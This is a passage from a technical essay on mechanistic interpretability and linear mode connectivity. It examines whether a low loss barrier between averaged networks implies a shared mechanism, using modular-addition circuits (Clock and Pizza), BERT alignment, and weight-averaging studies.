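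The remedy is to rescale and shift each channel of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation match the average of the two parents' values. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of an averaged ResNet-18 from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the parents' 95.5%. On ImageNet, it raised an averaged ResNet-50 from below 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 points below the parents. The parents' neurons had already been aligned in both cases, so reordering alone had left much of the barrier in place.

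The loss of variance also depends on how a network normalizes its activations. Batch normalization uses fixed statistics after training, so the loss of variance can build up from layer to layer. Layer normalization recalculates its statistics for each input, which partly restores the variance. The midpoint between aligned ResNet-20 networks had an accuracy of 34.7% with batch normalization and 88.4% with layer normalization. After correction, both reached 92.0%. Transformers usually recalculate their statistics too, which should partly protect them from this loss of variance.

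The same problem arises when researchers merge models trained for different tasks. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) fine-tuned copies of two separately pretrained networks on different tasks. The merged models performed poorly even after reordering, and their activations differed more from the original models' in deeper layers. Correcting the activations separately for each task improved the results considerably.

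However, lost variance isn't entirely independent of mechanism. A correlation of 0.4 means the matched neurons respond differently to many images, which might matter if sharing a mechanism requires the same internal algorithm. Under Lubana and colleagues' looser definition, the two networks can still be mechanistically similar, so lost variance is a greater problem for the necessity claim under this definition than under the stricter one.

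Correcting the activations doesn't rescue the claim either, because the barrier on the straight line between the aligned networks is still there.

### The alignment check on BERT

The alignment methods that Juneja and colleagues ran on their BERT models did not reorder any neurons within the attention heads. Fine-tuning changes pretrained weights relatively little, so when two models are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, each neuron should still resemble its counterpart more than any other neuron.

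The result makes it unlikely that the barriers come from neurons swapping places within the heads. It doesn't show whether the heads or the feed-forward neurons changed order, although a shared checkpoint makes that unlikely too.

A more serious limitation is that reordering is only one special case of the matrix M. A reordering moves whole neurons, whereas M can differ very slightly from the identity, so two copies could drift apart while every neuron keeps its place. Small differences can matter, since learned matching removed the remaining barrier in the vision transformers of Theus and colleagues mostly by making small changes to the rotation that weight matching had found. But those networks came from different random starts, and the drift between two copies of BERT may be too small to explain their barriers.

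Brown and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on these symmetries. They built hybrids that joined the first layers of one BERT model to the remaining layers of another. Changing M or reordering the heads or feed-forward neurons doesn't affect the output of a whole layer, so this couldn't make a hybrid fail. Reordering the residual stream could, but the same order has to apply throughout the network, so a mismatch would also have made hybrids that switched models early fail, and those worked well. The poor results of good-bad hybrids that switched late therefore suggest that the models compute differently, though they don't prove that this difference causes the loss barrier.

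A direct test would align the matrices inside the heads and then recompute the convexity gaps. If the gaps between the two clusters disappeared, models with different generalization strategies would be linearly connected. That would be evidence against the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim.

### How much a remaining barrier counts

The strength of a barrier as evidence of different mechanisms depends on how often the same alignment method leaves a barrier between networks that share a mechanism. Suppose networks with different mechanisms always have a barrier after alignment. If 80% of pairs with the same mechanism also have one, finding a barrier multiplies the odds of different mechanisms by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. If 5% do, it multiplies the odds by 20.

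Nearly all pairs of separately trained transformers have a barrier between them before alignment, so finding one is almost no evidence about their mechanisms. The same is true of most transformers when they are aligned by reordering alone. For small vision transformers, learned matching with rotation removed the barriers between networks that differed only in their seeds. If the same method left a barrier between two such networks trained on different cues, that would be much better evidence that the cues had led to different mechanisms. For the GPT-2 models, a barrier would have to be clearly higher than 0.41 to be comparable evidence, because that much remained between models trained on the same data.

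Fine-tuned copies of one model need less alignment than independently trained models, so a barrier between them is more informative even if they haven't been aligned. But the barrier still doesn't show that their mechanisms differ, since a large learning rate or a long distance between the weights could also produce it.

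## Modular addition networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers need two networks that share a mechanism to test the necessity claim, and two that don't to test the sufficiency claim. With BERT and the image classifiers, they could only infer mechanisms from how the models responded to unusual inputs. Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a better test because researchers have worked out from the weights how some of them compute their answers.

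The best-studied task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2. A network receives a and b and must pick the c for which a + b = c (mod p). With p = 59, a common choice, there are only 59² = 3,481 questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. If two networks answer every question correctly, their answers match on any diagnostic test set. They can still differ in their confidence and in how they compute, so this task suits the strictest standard of sameness, which requires the same internal algorithm.

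### Adding angles

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two algorithms that trained networks use for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had already found one of them, the Clock, in a small transformer, but the other, the Pizza, was new.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The network stores each number a as the point

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p.

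The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far adding 1 moves a number around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, adding 1 moves it 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their coordinates are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0).

The Clock adds the two angles. It has only the coordinates to work with, so it multiplies them according to the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
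sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 8 and 6, the first line gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and the second gives (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60°, where the number 2 sits. The last layer then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit:

Q_abc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the far side of the circle, scores −1.

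The Clock has to multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this because the weight it gives each position depends on the input.

### Averaging points

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead of multiplying the inputs. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which is at 210°, halfway between 240° and 180°, and 0.866 from the center of the circle.

The sum 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint lies at 30°, in exactly the opposite direction. In fact, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on a single line through the center, and every other sum has its own line. The region around each line is a pair of opposite slices, which explains the name. To find the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Doubling 30° gives 60°, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°. The resulting logits are

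Q_abc = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm's logits equal the Clock's logits multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the logit is 0.866 for the correct answer, 2, and 0.75 for its neighbors, 1 and 3.

ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues give an example circuit that turns the midpoint for 8 and 6 into the point (0.317, 0.612). Exact doubling would give (0.433, 0.75), but the approximate point, at about 63°, is still closest to 2. They found similar but more complicated circuits in trained networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input, without explaining how its neurons produce them.

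The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints for 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 are both at the center, although the sums are 10 and 0. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are far apart on one circle may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was only 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. A Clock network with three circles had 100% accuracy.

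### Two measures for telling them apart

The Pizza network in these experiments was a transformer with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight regardless of the input, while the Clock network had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify such networks automatically.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two inputs:

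s = average over (a, b, c) of cosine(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b).

The Pizza algorithm's logits depend only on the sum E_a + E_b, so the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are equal and their cosine similarity, s, is 1. For the Clock algorithm, differentiating the formula gives gradients at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so s is cos(w(a − b)). This is 0.5 for a = 8 and b = 6, and averages 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary network scored 0.33.

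Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs that are equally far apart:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with b − a = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

In a perfect Pizza network, the correct logit depends only on the distance between a and b, so q is 0. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock. However, a perfect Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so q would be zero divided by zero. A high q in a real network therefore reflects variation in the correct logit that the Clock algorithm doesn't explain.

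The two measures usually agreed. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention was a blend of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some networks near the switch may use both. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers stored the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The algorithms of the rest are mostly unexplained.

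### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to add 8 and 6 modulo 12 using remainders. Dividing by 3 leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The only number below 12 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so the answer is 2.

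Each frequency in a network acts as a vaguer clue of this kind, favoring a group of numbers close together on that circle. The right answer is the only one that all the clues favor. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are like two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

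Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further. They downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as their examples and examined the values entering the ReLU neurons. In their model, which fits first-layer neurons well, a neuron receives

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ = ψ in every neuron with a given frequency, those neurons depend only on E_a + E_b, and their values form a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons' values depend on both positions separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two principal components explained over 99% of the variation, so the values form a disc. A torus appeared only in networks without attention that received the two inputs side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues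 conclude that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm and that the ideal Clock does not occur naturally.

Both groups may be right about what they measured. The disc describes the values neurons receive for the 3,481 actual questions. Gradient symmetricity also depends on what would happen if a stored point moved slightly, perhaps off the circle, and the two networks clearly differ in that respect. So they may pass nearly the same information to their neurons but obtain it in different ways. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on whether the steps before the neurons count as part of the algorithm. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still describe the two as qualitatively different.

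*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by requiring researchers to specify which changes to a network a comparison allows. A lookup table with a separate entry for each question permits p²(p − 1) independent changes to the predictions, because each entry can change without affecting the others. A shared rule that depends only on a + b − c permits p − 1. For p = 5, the totals are 100 and 4. In a single trained network, Lžičař measured 100 when any weight could change and 4 when only changes consistent with the shared rule were allowed. Even when every weight is known, whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on which changes are allowed.

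### The same information in unrelated directions

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares networks by the part of their activity that a task requires. The method finds directions in a layer's activations that vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. Schiffman calls the space these directions span a core if keeping only that space preserves accuracy and removing it reduces accuracy to near chance.

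Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The networks' weights had a cosine similarity near zero. Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and these cores were nearly at right angles, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. Yet canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated linear combinations of two sets of variables, gave correlations near 0.99.

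The low overlap is not evidence of different mechanisms. Networks trained from different seeds need not use the same directions, and two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05. But the high correlation is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems. If each core records only which of the four states is current, it contains four points in three dimensions. A linear transformation with a shift can map any such set of points onto any other, unless the points lie in a plane. The correlation would then be close to 1 however the networks computed the state.

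Schiffman's modular addition experiment used three two-layer transformers and p = 53. Schiffman fitted a linear rule to how each core changes when the sum increases by 1, and in all three networks the rule was a set of rotations. The networks had learned the same kind of computation, but with different frequencies.

With ten times as much training, the number of frequencies rose almost to the maximum of 26, as long as weight decay continued. Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, so the total penalty is smaller when a network spreads the work over more frequencies. For example, two equally useful frequencies at half strength incur 2 × (½)² = ½ the penalty of one at full strength. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had learned the task, they kept only a few frequencies.

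Schiffman did not interpolate between any of these networks. The paper also covers six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, that each use a single direction to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Linear interpolation isn't possible between models with different architectures, so the necessity claim can only apply to pairs with the same architecture.

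### Curved paths between solutions

Curved low-loss paths exist on this task too. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of two-layer transformers to add modulo 97 and joined each pair with their layer-by-layer method. Along the path, the loss on all 9,409 questions stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave similar results. They conjecture that all the low-loss solutions form one connected region.

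Tian and colleagues did not identify the algorithm or the frequencies of the networks at the ends of their paths. Since Schiffman's networks had different frequencies in each run, these networks probably did too. If so, the frequencies change somewhere along the path while the answers stay almost perfect. The curved paths between BERT models could pass through networks that gave different answers on HANS. Here nearly every answer is the same along the whole path, so we can't tell from a curved path which solution a network has found. Tian and colleagues distinguish their result from linear mode connectivity and do not report the loss along straight lines.

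### Neurons without a counterpart

Networks that use the same algorithm at different frequencies might be counterexamples to the necessity claim. The argument in this subsection is inferred from how these networks work, and no one appears to have tested it on trained networks.

It assumes that each neuron uses one frequency. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, if the layer is wide enough and the right answers outscore the wrong ones by the largest possible margin. McCracken and colleagues found it approximately true of ReLU networks, although *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that a ReLU neuron trained by itself need not settle on one frequency.

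Suppose p = 59, network A uses only frequency 17, and network B uses only frequency 3. Permutation alignment would have to pair A's neurons with B's. As a function of the input a, a neuron's weights follow a cosine wave. Waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated, whatever their phases φ and ψ:

Σ over a of cos(2π·17a/59 + φ) · cos(2π·3a/59 + ψ) = 0.

All pairings are therefore equally bad, so reordering the neurons can't help. Rotating a transformer's residual stream can't help either. A rotation can move A's circle into the same plane as B's, but it can't change the order of the numbers around the circle. In network A, the neighbors of 0 are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than a multiple of 59. In network B, they are 20 and 39.

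This doesn't prove that averaging would give wrong answers. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov gives a formula for the weights of a one-hidden-layer network that squares its inputs, and one can use formulas of this kind to build a network with any chosen frequency. Suppose A and B are built this way, with many neurons whose phases are spread evenly and independently. The products that mix the two frequencies then cancel out when summed over the neurons, and the interpolated network's logits are

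f(θ(α)) = (1 − α)³ f_A + α³ f_B.

The power is three because each term multiplies two input weights and one output weight. At the midpoint, the logits are one eighth of the sum of A's and B's logits. Both networks' logits peak at the right answer, so the midpoint network still answers every question correctly.

But the averaged network is much less confident. In a simplified example where every wrong answer's logit is 12 below the right answer's in both original networks, each has a loss of about 0.0004. At the midpoint the gap is only 3, and the loss is about 1.36. The loss barrier is therefore large even though accuracy doesn't drop, and multiplying the averaged network's logits by four removes it. Like the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues, the averaged network runs both original networks' computations side by side. With fewer neurons, the mixed products wouldn't cancel completely,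 and the averaged network could also make mistakes.

A defender of the necessity claim could argue that the frequency is part of the mechanism, so the two networks don't share one. For example, the networks rank the wrong answers differently because they place different numbers next to each other.

Another defense is to count relabeling the numbers as a symmetry. Multiplying every number by 21 modulo 59 turns frequency 17 into frequency 3, and the network still adds correctly, because 21a + 21b = 21(a + b). McCracken and colleagues use this kind of relabeling to compare neurons with different frequencies. However, relabeling changes the logits for individual questions, so it is a symmetry of the task, and the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues allows only symmetries of the architecture. Relabeling also rarely helps when networks use several frequencies, because it multiplies them all by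 the same number. Multiplying by 21, for example, turns frequencies 17, 3 and 44 into 3, 4 and 39. There are 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies, and relabeling can turn a given set into at most 28 others.

The problem should disappear if both networks use every frequency. The theorem in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* covers such networks, because each frequency is used by at least one neuron, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a network with 1,024 neurons trained to add modulo 15 spread its neurons almost evenly over the frequencies. Almost every neuron in one such network should have a close match in another. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies if they receive the numbers directly, but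 far fewer if they also learn how to represent the numbers or have more layers.

### Networks compiled from programs

One could avoid the dispute over what trained networks compute by writing the algorithm first. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for transformer computations, into the weights of a transformer.

Lžičař used it to compile two programs for the same rule, which checks whether the previous symbol is a and the current one is b. Their outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four symbols. Lžičař then tested whether small changes along the internal directions a program uses could account for the effect of removing them. At the intermediate steps, the program's own directions did so almost perfectly, while other named directions left a relative error of at least 0.67. At the final output, random directions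 did as well as the program's own. Lžičař did not average the two networks' weights.

Compiled weights also look unlike the weights that SGD finds, which the conjecture is mainly about. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reduces this problem by translating compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. The translated transformers would be better for testing linear connectivity, but no one appears to have used them for this.

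### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured the loss barrier between modular addition networks after identifying their algorithms. Such an experiment would need several kinds of network pairs, because whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. In the table, a Fourier network is one that uses circles, through either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

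| Pair of networks | All Fourier networks count as one mechanism | Clock and Pizza count as different | Frequencies count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, same frequencies | Same | Same | Same |
| Same algorithm, different frequencies | Same | Same | Different |
| Clock and Pizza, same frequencies | Same | Different | Different |
| Fourier network and lookup table | Different | Different | Different |

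The necessity claim predicts a low barrier wherever the table says "same", and the sufficiency claim predicts a high barrier wherever it says "different". The top and bottom rows give the clearest tests because their classification doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved.

Independent runs are unlikely to produce networks with the same frequencies, unless long training with weight decay has filled in nearly all the frequencies. One could instead build such networks from a formula like Gromov's and train them a little further. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes how to check a network's frequencies by measuring each neuron's strength at each frequency, then testing how keeping or removing the strongest frequencies changes accuracy. The check should come late in training, because Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, found that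 a network's frequencies kept changing long after it reached perfect accuracy.

One can average a Clock and a Pizza network only if they have the same architecture. Setting a standard transformer's query and key weights to zero makes its attention constant, so one can rewrite a Pizza network exactly as a standard transformer after rescaling its output weights. For the disc and the torus, a network that receives its two inputs side by side can reproduce one that adds them if it uses the same first-layer weights for both inputs. For the lookup table, *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) gives a framework that covers both Fourier solutions and perfect memorization.

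The search for an alignment should cover all the known symmetries of the architecture and be run from several starting points. A useful control is to align a network with a copy of itself whose neurons have been reordered and whose residual stream has been rotated. A perfect alignment exists for this pair, so if the search doesn't find it, the barriers that remain between other pairs are weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

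The experiment should also vary the networks' width, since very wide networks can have a low barrier without sharing anything. Besides the ordinary loss barrier, it should report accuracy and the loss after rescaling the logits, to distinguish wrong answers from lower confidence. If the parents use different frequencies, the averaged network's logits also show how much each parent contributes. Measuring these contributions away from the midpoint shows whether the outputs interpolate linearly or follow the cubic formula for squared inputs.

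A low barrier between a Fourier network and a lookup-table network would refute the claim that a low barrier is sufficient for a shared mechanism, under every definition in the table. Refuting the claim that a low barrier is necessary as firmly would require a high barrier between networks with the same algorithm and frequencies, measured with an alignment method that passes the control.

The result for networks with different frequencies is harder to predict. The simple model suggests that rescaling removes most of the loss barrier if the networks are wide. If a barrier remains, one has to give up the necessity claim or count frequency as part of the mechanism. The second option would preserve the claim, but it would then apply to very few pairs of independently trained transformers, since their frequencies usually differ.

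## Models that average well but use different features

Nobody has tested the sufficiency claim on modular addition networks with known algorithms, but it can be tested more roughly on full-sized models. Researchers often average the weights of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, because the average tends to do better on unfamiliar data than the models it combines. The averaged model lies on the line between them, so this works only if the loss stays low there. Finding two models that average well but use different features would therefore show that a low barrier doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. Unlike the two-cue example and last-layer retraining, these cases don't rely on a convex loss, because fine-tuning changes all the layers.

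### Images that both parents get wrong

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), Lin, Tan and colleagues examined averages of two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One had only its original pretraining, and the other had further training on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues introduced this kind of average in 2022 as WiSE-FT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

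| Test images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a recreated test set) | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a ResNet-50) | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| ObjectNet (cluttered scenes, odd poses) | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
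| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

The averaged model outperforms the two models it combines on every test set, although those two generalize differently. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 points on ImageNet-V2 and lowered it by 12 points on artistic renditions.

Lin and colleagues found that much of the average's gain came from images that both parents got wrong. Both parents were right and the average wrong on only about 0.5% of each dataset. When exactly one parent was right, the average sometimes did worse than the better parent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which lets its mistakes outweigh the other model's correct answers. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, but its mean confidence was above 70%.

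They explain how averaging corrects mistakes using a picture of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and gives dog, cow and camel the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0). The other uses shape and fur, and gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both are wrong, but their average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which correctly ranks dog first. Averaging keeps the dog score because both models use shape, and halves the cow and camel scores because each comes from a spurious cue that only one model uses.

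Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction support this account, since the two versions of CLIP relied on different regions. This evidence is fairly weak, because a heat map shows which regions a model used but not which features it detected there.

This pair of models is also not a clear counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because the pretrained version is 13 points worse on ImageNet. A defender could say the claim covers only networks that both do well on the same data.

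### Disjoint features in a two-layer model

Lin and colleagues also analyze a simple model with three classes. It has a selector Φ, which picks out features of the input x, and a classifier w, which turns them into class scores:

f(x) = wᵀ(xΦ).

Each selected feature adds one point to the class it indicates. Invariant features always indicate the right class. Spurious features do so in the training data, but on shifted data each one indicates a randomly drawn class with probability p.

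Suppose networks A and B each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. On shifted data, A is wrong if its three spurious features all indicate the same wrong class, since that class then has three points and the correct class has two. If two of them indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the first wrong class ties with the correct class, and A is wrong half the time. The combined error rate is 5p³/27, so A is right 86.5% of the time when p = 0.9.

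A model that combines A and B has four invariant and six spurious features. At least four of the spurious ones must now indicate the same wrong class to cause a mistake, so accuracy rises to 97.3%. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6% and 97.4%. (One of their propositions gives a single network's error rate as p³/9, which doesn't match these simulations.)

An output ensemble averages the two networks' scores, whereas averaging their weights gives

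f(x) = ¼(w_A + w_B)ᵀ x(Φ_A + Φ_B).

If networks A and B share no features, neither one's classifier responds to the features the other selects. The mixed terms are then zero, so the averaged network's scores are half the output ensemble's and its predictions are the same. The averaged network runs both computations side by side, as in the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues.

In this example, each parent network gives the right class a score of 5 and the others 0 on training data, so its cross-entropy loss is about 0.013. At the midpoint, the right class scores 2.5 and the loss is about 0.15, which makes the loss barrier about 0.14. Every network on the line between the parents classifies the training data correctly, although the parents have no features in common. Because the selector and classifier are multiplied together, this result doesn't depend on the loss being convex.

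When two networks' weights are averaged, a feature that both use counts twice in the summed selector and twice in the summed classifier, so it has four times the influence of an unshared one. In an output ensemble it has only twice the influence. Averaging weights should therefore work better than averaging outputs if the shared features are mostly invariant. Lin and colleagues found that it did on the ImageNet variants, but not on pictures of scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should teach few of the relevant invariant features. They acknowledge that they have not proved that models share more of their invariant features than of their spurious ones.

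### Thirty-two colored patches

Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 10 classes, to test the role of diverse features. Each image has 32 colored patches, and in the training data the color of every patch predicts the digit perfectly. In the test data, each patch takes a random color with probability p. A control dataset, SingleColorMNIST, gives all 32 patches the same color, so there is only one spurious cue.

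Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small two-layer networks from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted test data, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| p | 32 cues, one network | 32 cues, ensemble of two | One cue, one network | One cue, ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 48.6 | 55.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
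| 0.9 | 26.0 | 29.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

The ensemble helped only when the networks could rely on different cues. With 16 networks and p = 0.8, accuracy rose to 64.9% on the images with 32 cues but stayed below 28% on those with one. When Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time, they found that each network relied on its own subset of the patches and that the ensemble relied on more of them.

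The networks trained with one cue seem to have ignored the digits almost completely. At p = 0.9, they scored 19.3%, and using color alone would give 19%, because the color is unchanged 10% of the time and right by chance another 9%. On the images with 32 cues, much of the gain on shifted data probably came from pooling more spurious cues, so such a gain is not evidence that a model has learned the intended feature.

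Lin and colleagues averaged only the networks' outputs, so this experiment doesn't test the sufficiency claim directly. They left weight averaging on this dataset to future work, since it normally requires a shared pretrained model. But the result weakens one defense of the link between barriers and mechanisms. The theorem of Lubana and colleagues doesn't cover cues of equal complexity. They consider this exception unrealistic because they expect SGD to learn all such cues, yet each network here relied on only some of the 32 equally simple patches.

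### Separate runs make different mistakes

Two models fine-tuned on the same data make a fairer test than the two versions of CLIP, because they do about equally well on familiar examples. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of an ImageNet model with different data orders, image augmentations and training settings, then averaged the copies' weights (*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2022).

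The measure of diversity was the number of test images that only one of two networks gets wrong, divided by the number that both get wrong. For example, if two networks each misclassify 30 images and 20 of these are the same, then 20 images are misclassified by only one network and 20 by both, so the ratio is 1. If only 10 are the same, the ratio is 40/10 = 4.

The researchers trained networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs of household objects, and tested them on artworks. Networks from separate runs were more diverse than networks saved at different points of one run. The more diverse the networks were, the more the averaged network's accuracy exceeded their mean individual accuracy, and this relationship was steeper when more networks were averaged. A single network classified 62.9% of the artworks correctly. Averaging networks saved during one run gave 65.0%, and averaging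 networks from 20 separate runs gave 67.3%. Combining runs with three different training objectives raised this to 68.4%, so networks trained with different objectives can also average well.

Ramé and colleagues explain the gain by comparing weight averaging with an output ensemble. For M networks and squared loss, the expected error is approximately

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance,

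plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the networks' weights. Covariance measures how similarly the networks' predictions deviate from their mean. If all the networks make the same predictions, covariance equals variance and averaging gains nothing. Diverse networks have lower covariance, but they may also be farther apart, and averaging fails if they are too far apart to be linearly connected. This happened when the runs used extreme training settings or started from different classifiers. The average could then be worse than the networks it combined.

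Averaging doesn't reduce bias, meaning errors that all the networks tend to make. Ramé and colleagues found that it didn't help on colored digits when the relation between color and label was reversed at test time.

These results show that networks can average well and still fail on different images. This rules out the version of the sufficiency claim that says networks that average well must make the same predictions. The results don't prove that the networks use different features, because two networks with the same features and slightly different weights would also disagree on borderline images.

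### Diversity inside one convex region

The copies that Yunis trained after a shared phase are similarly diverse, although they form the corners of a convex region of low loss. In one experiment with over 300 copies of a small image classifier, the region extended in about as many independent directions as that many points allow. The copies were also about as far from each other as each had moved during training, so they were not near-duplicates.

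Yunis also counted the training examples that every copy in every region got right, and found fewer than every copy in a single region got right. The count over all regions can't be higher, because more networks have to get each example right, so the lower count alone doesn't show that networks in one region are more alike than networks in different regions. Comparing pairs of networks, as Ramé and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

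The copies shared a few of the strongest components of their weight matrices but almost none of the rest. Yunis also found that removing the weaker half of each matrix's components, except in the final layer, reduces performance only slightly. Connected networks may therefore share the components that matter most for the task and differ in weaker ones that affect fewer examples.

### Planted shortcuts that averaging removes

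Training networks with different artificial shortcuts is a more direct test, because researchers know which shortcut each network learned. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) trained models this way on the same task and interpolated between their weights. Accuracy on the original task stayed high along the line between them, but the ability to use the shortcuts disappeared partway. When two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, their average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and tended to lose the others.

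This is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim, because performance on the original task stays high all along the line between the models, yet the models respond to different cues. Performance on examples with a shortcut changes sharply along the line, which tests on ordinary data don't show, so the models are not mechanistically connected by the stricter definition of Lubana and colleagues.

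The researchers also used Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Knowledge the models shared depended on similar weights in each model, while unshared knowledge depended on different weights. This would explain why averaging the models preserves shared knowledge but weakens the rest.

### Averaging two styles of answering

In language models, the difference can be visible in the output. The Instruct version of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answers directly, while the Thinking version first writes out a long chain of reasoning. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) averaged the two versions' weights in different proportions and tested the resulting models on five sets of mathematics problems.

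| Weight of the Thinking version | Accuracy (%) | Answers with explicit reasoning (%) | Length relative to Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 64 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 100 | 73 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |

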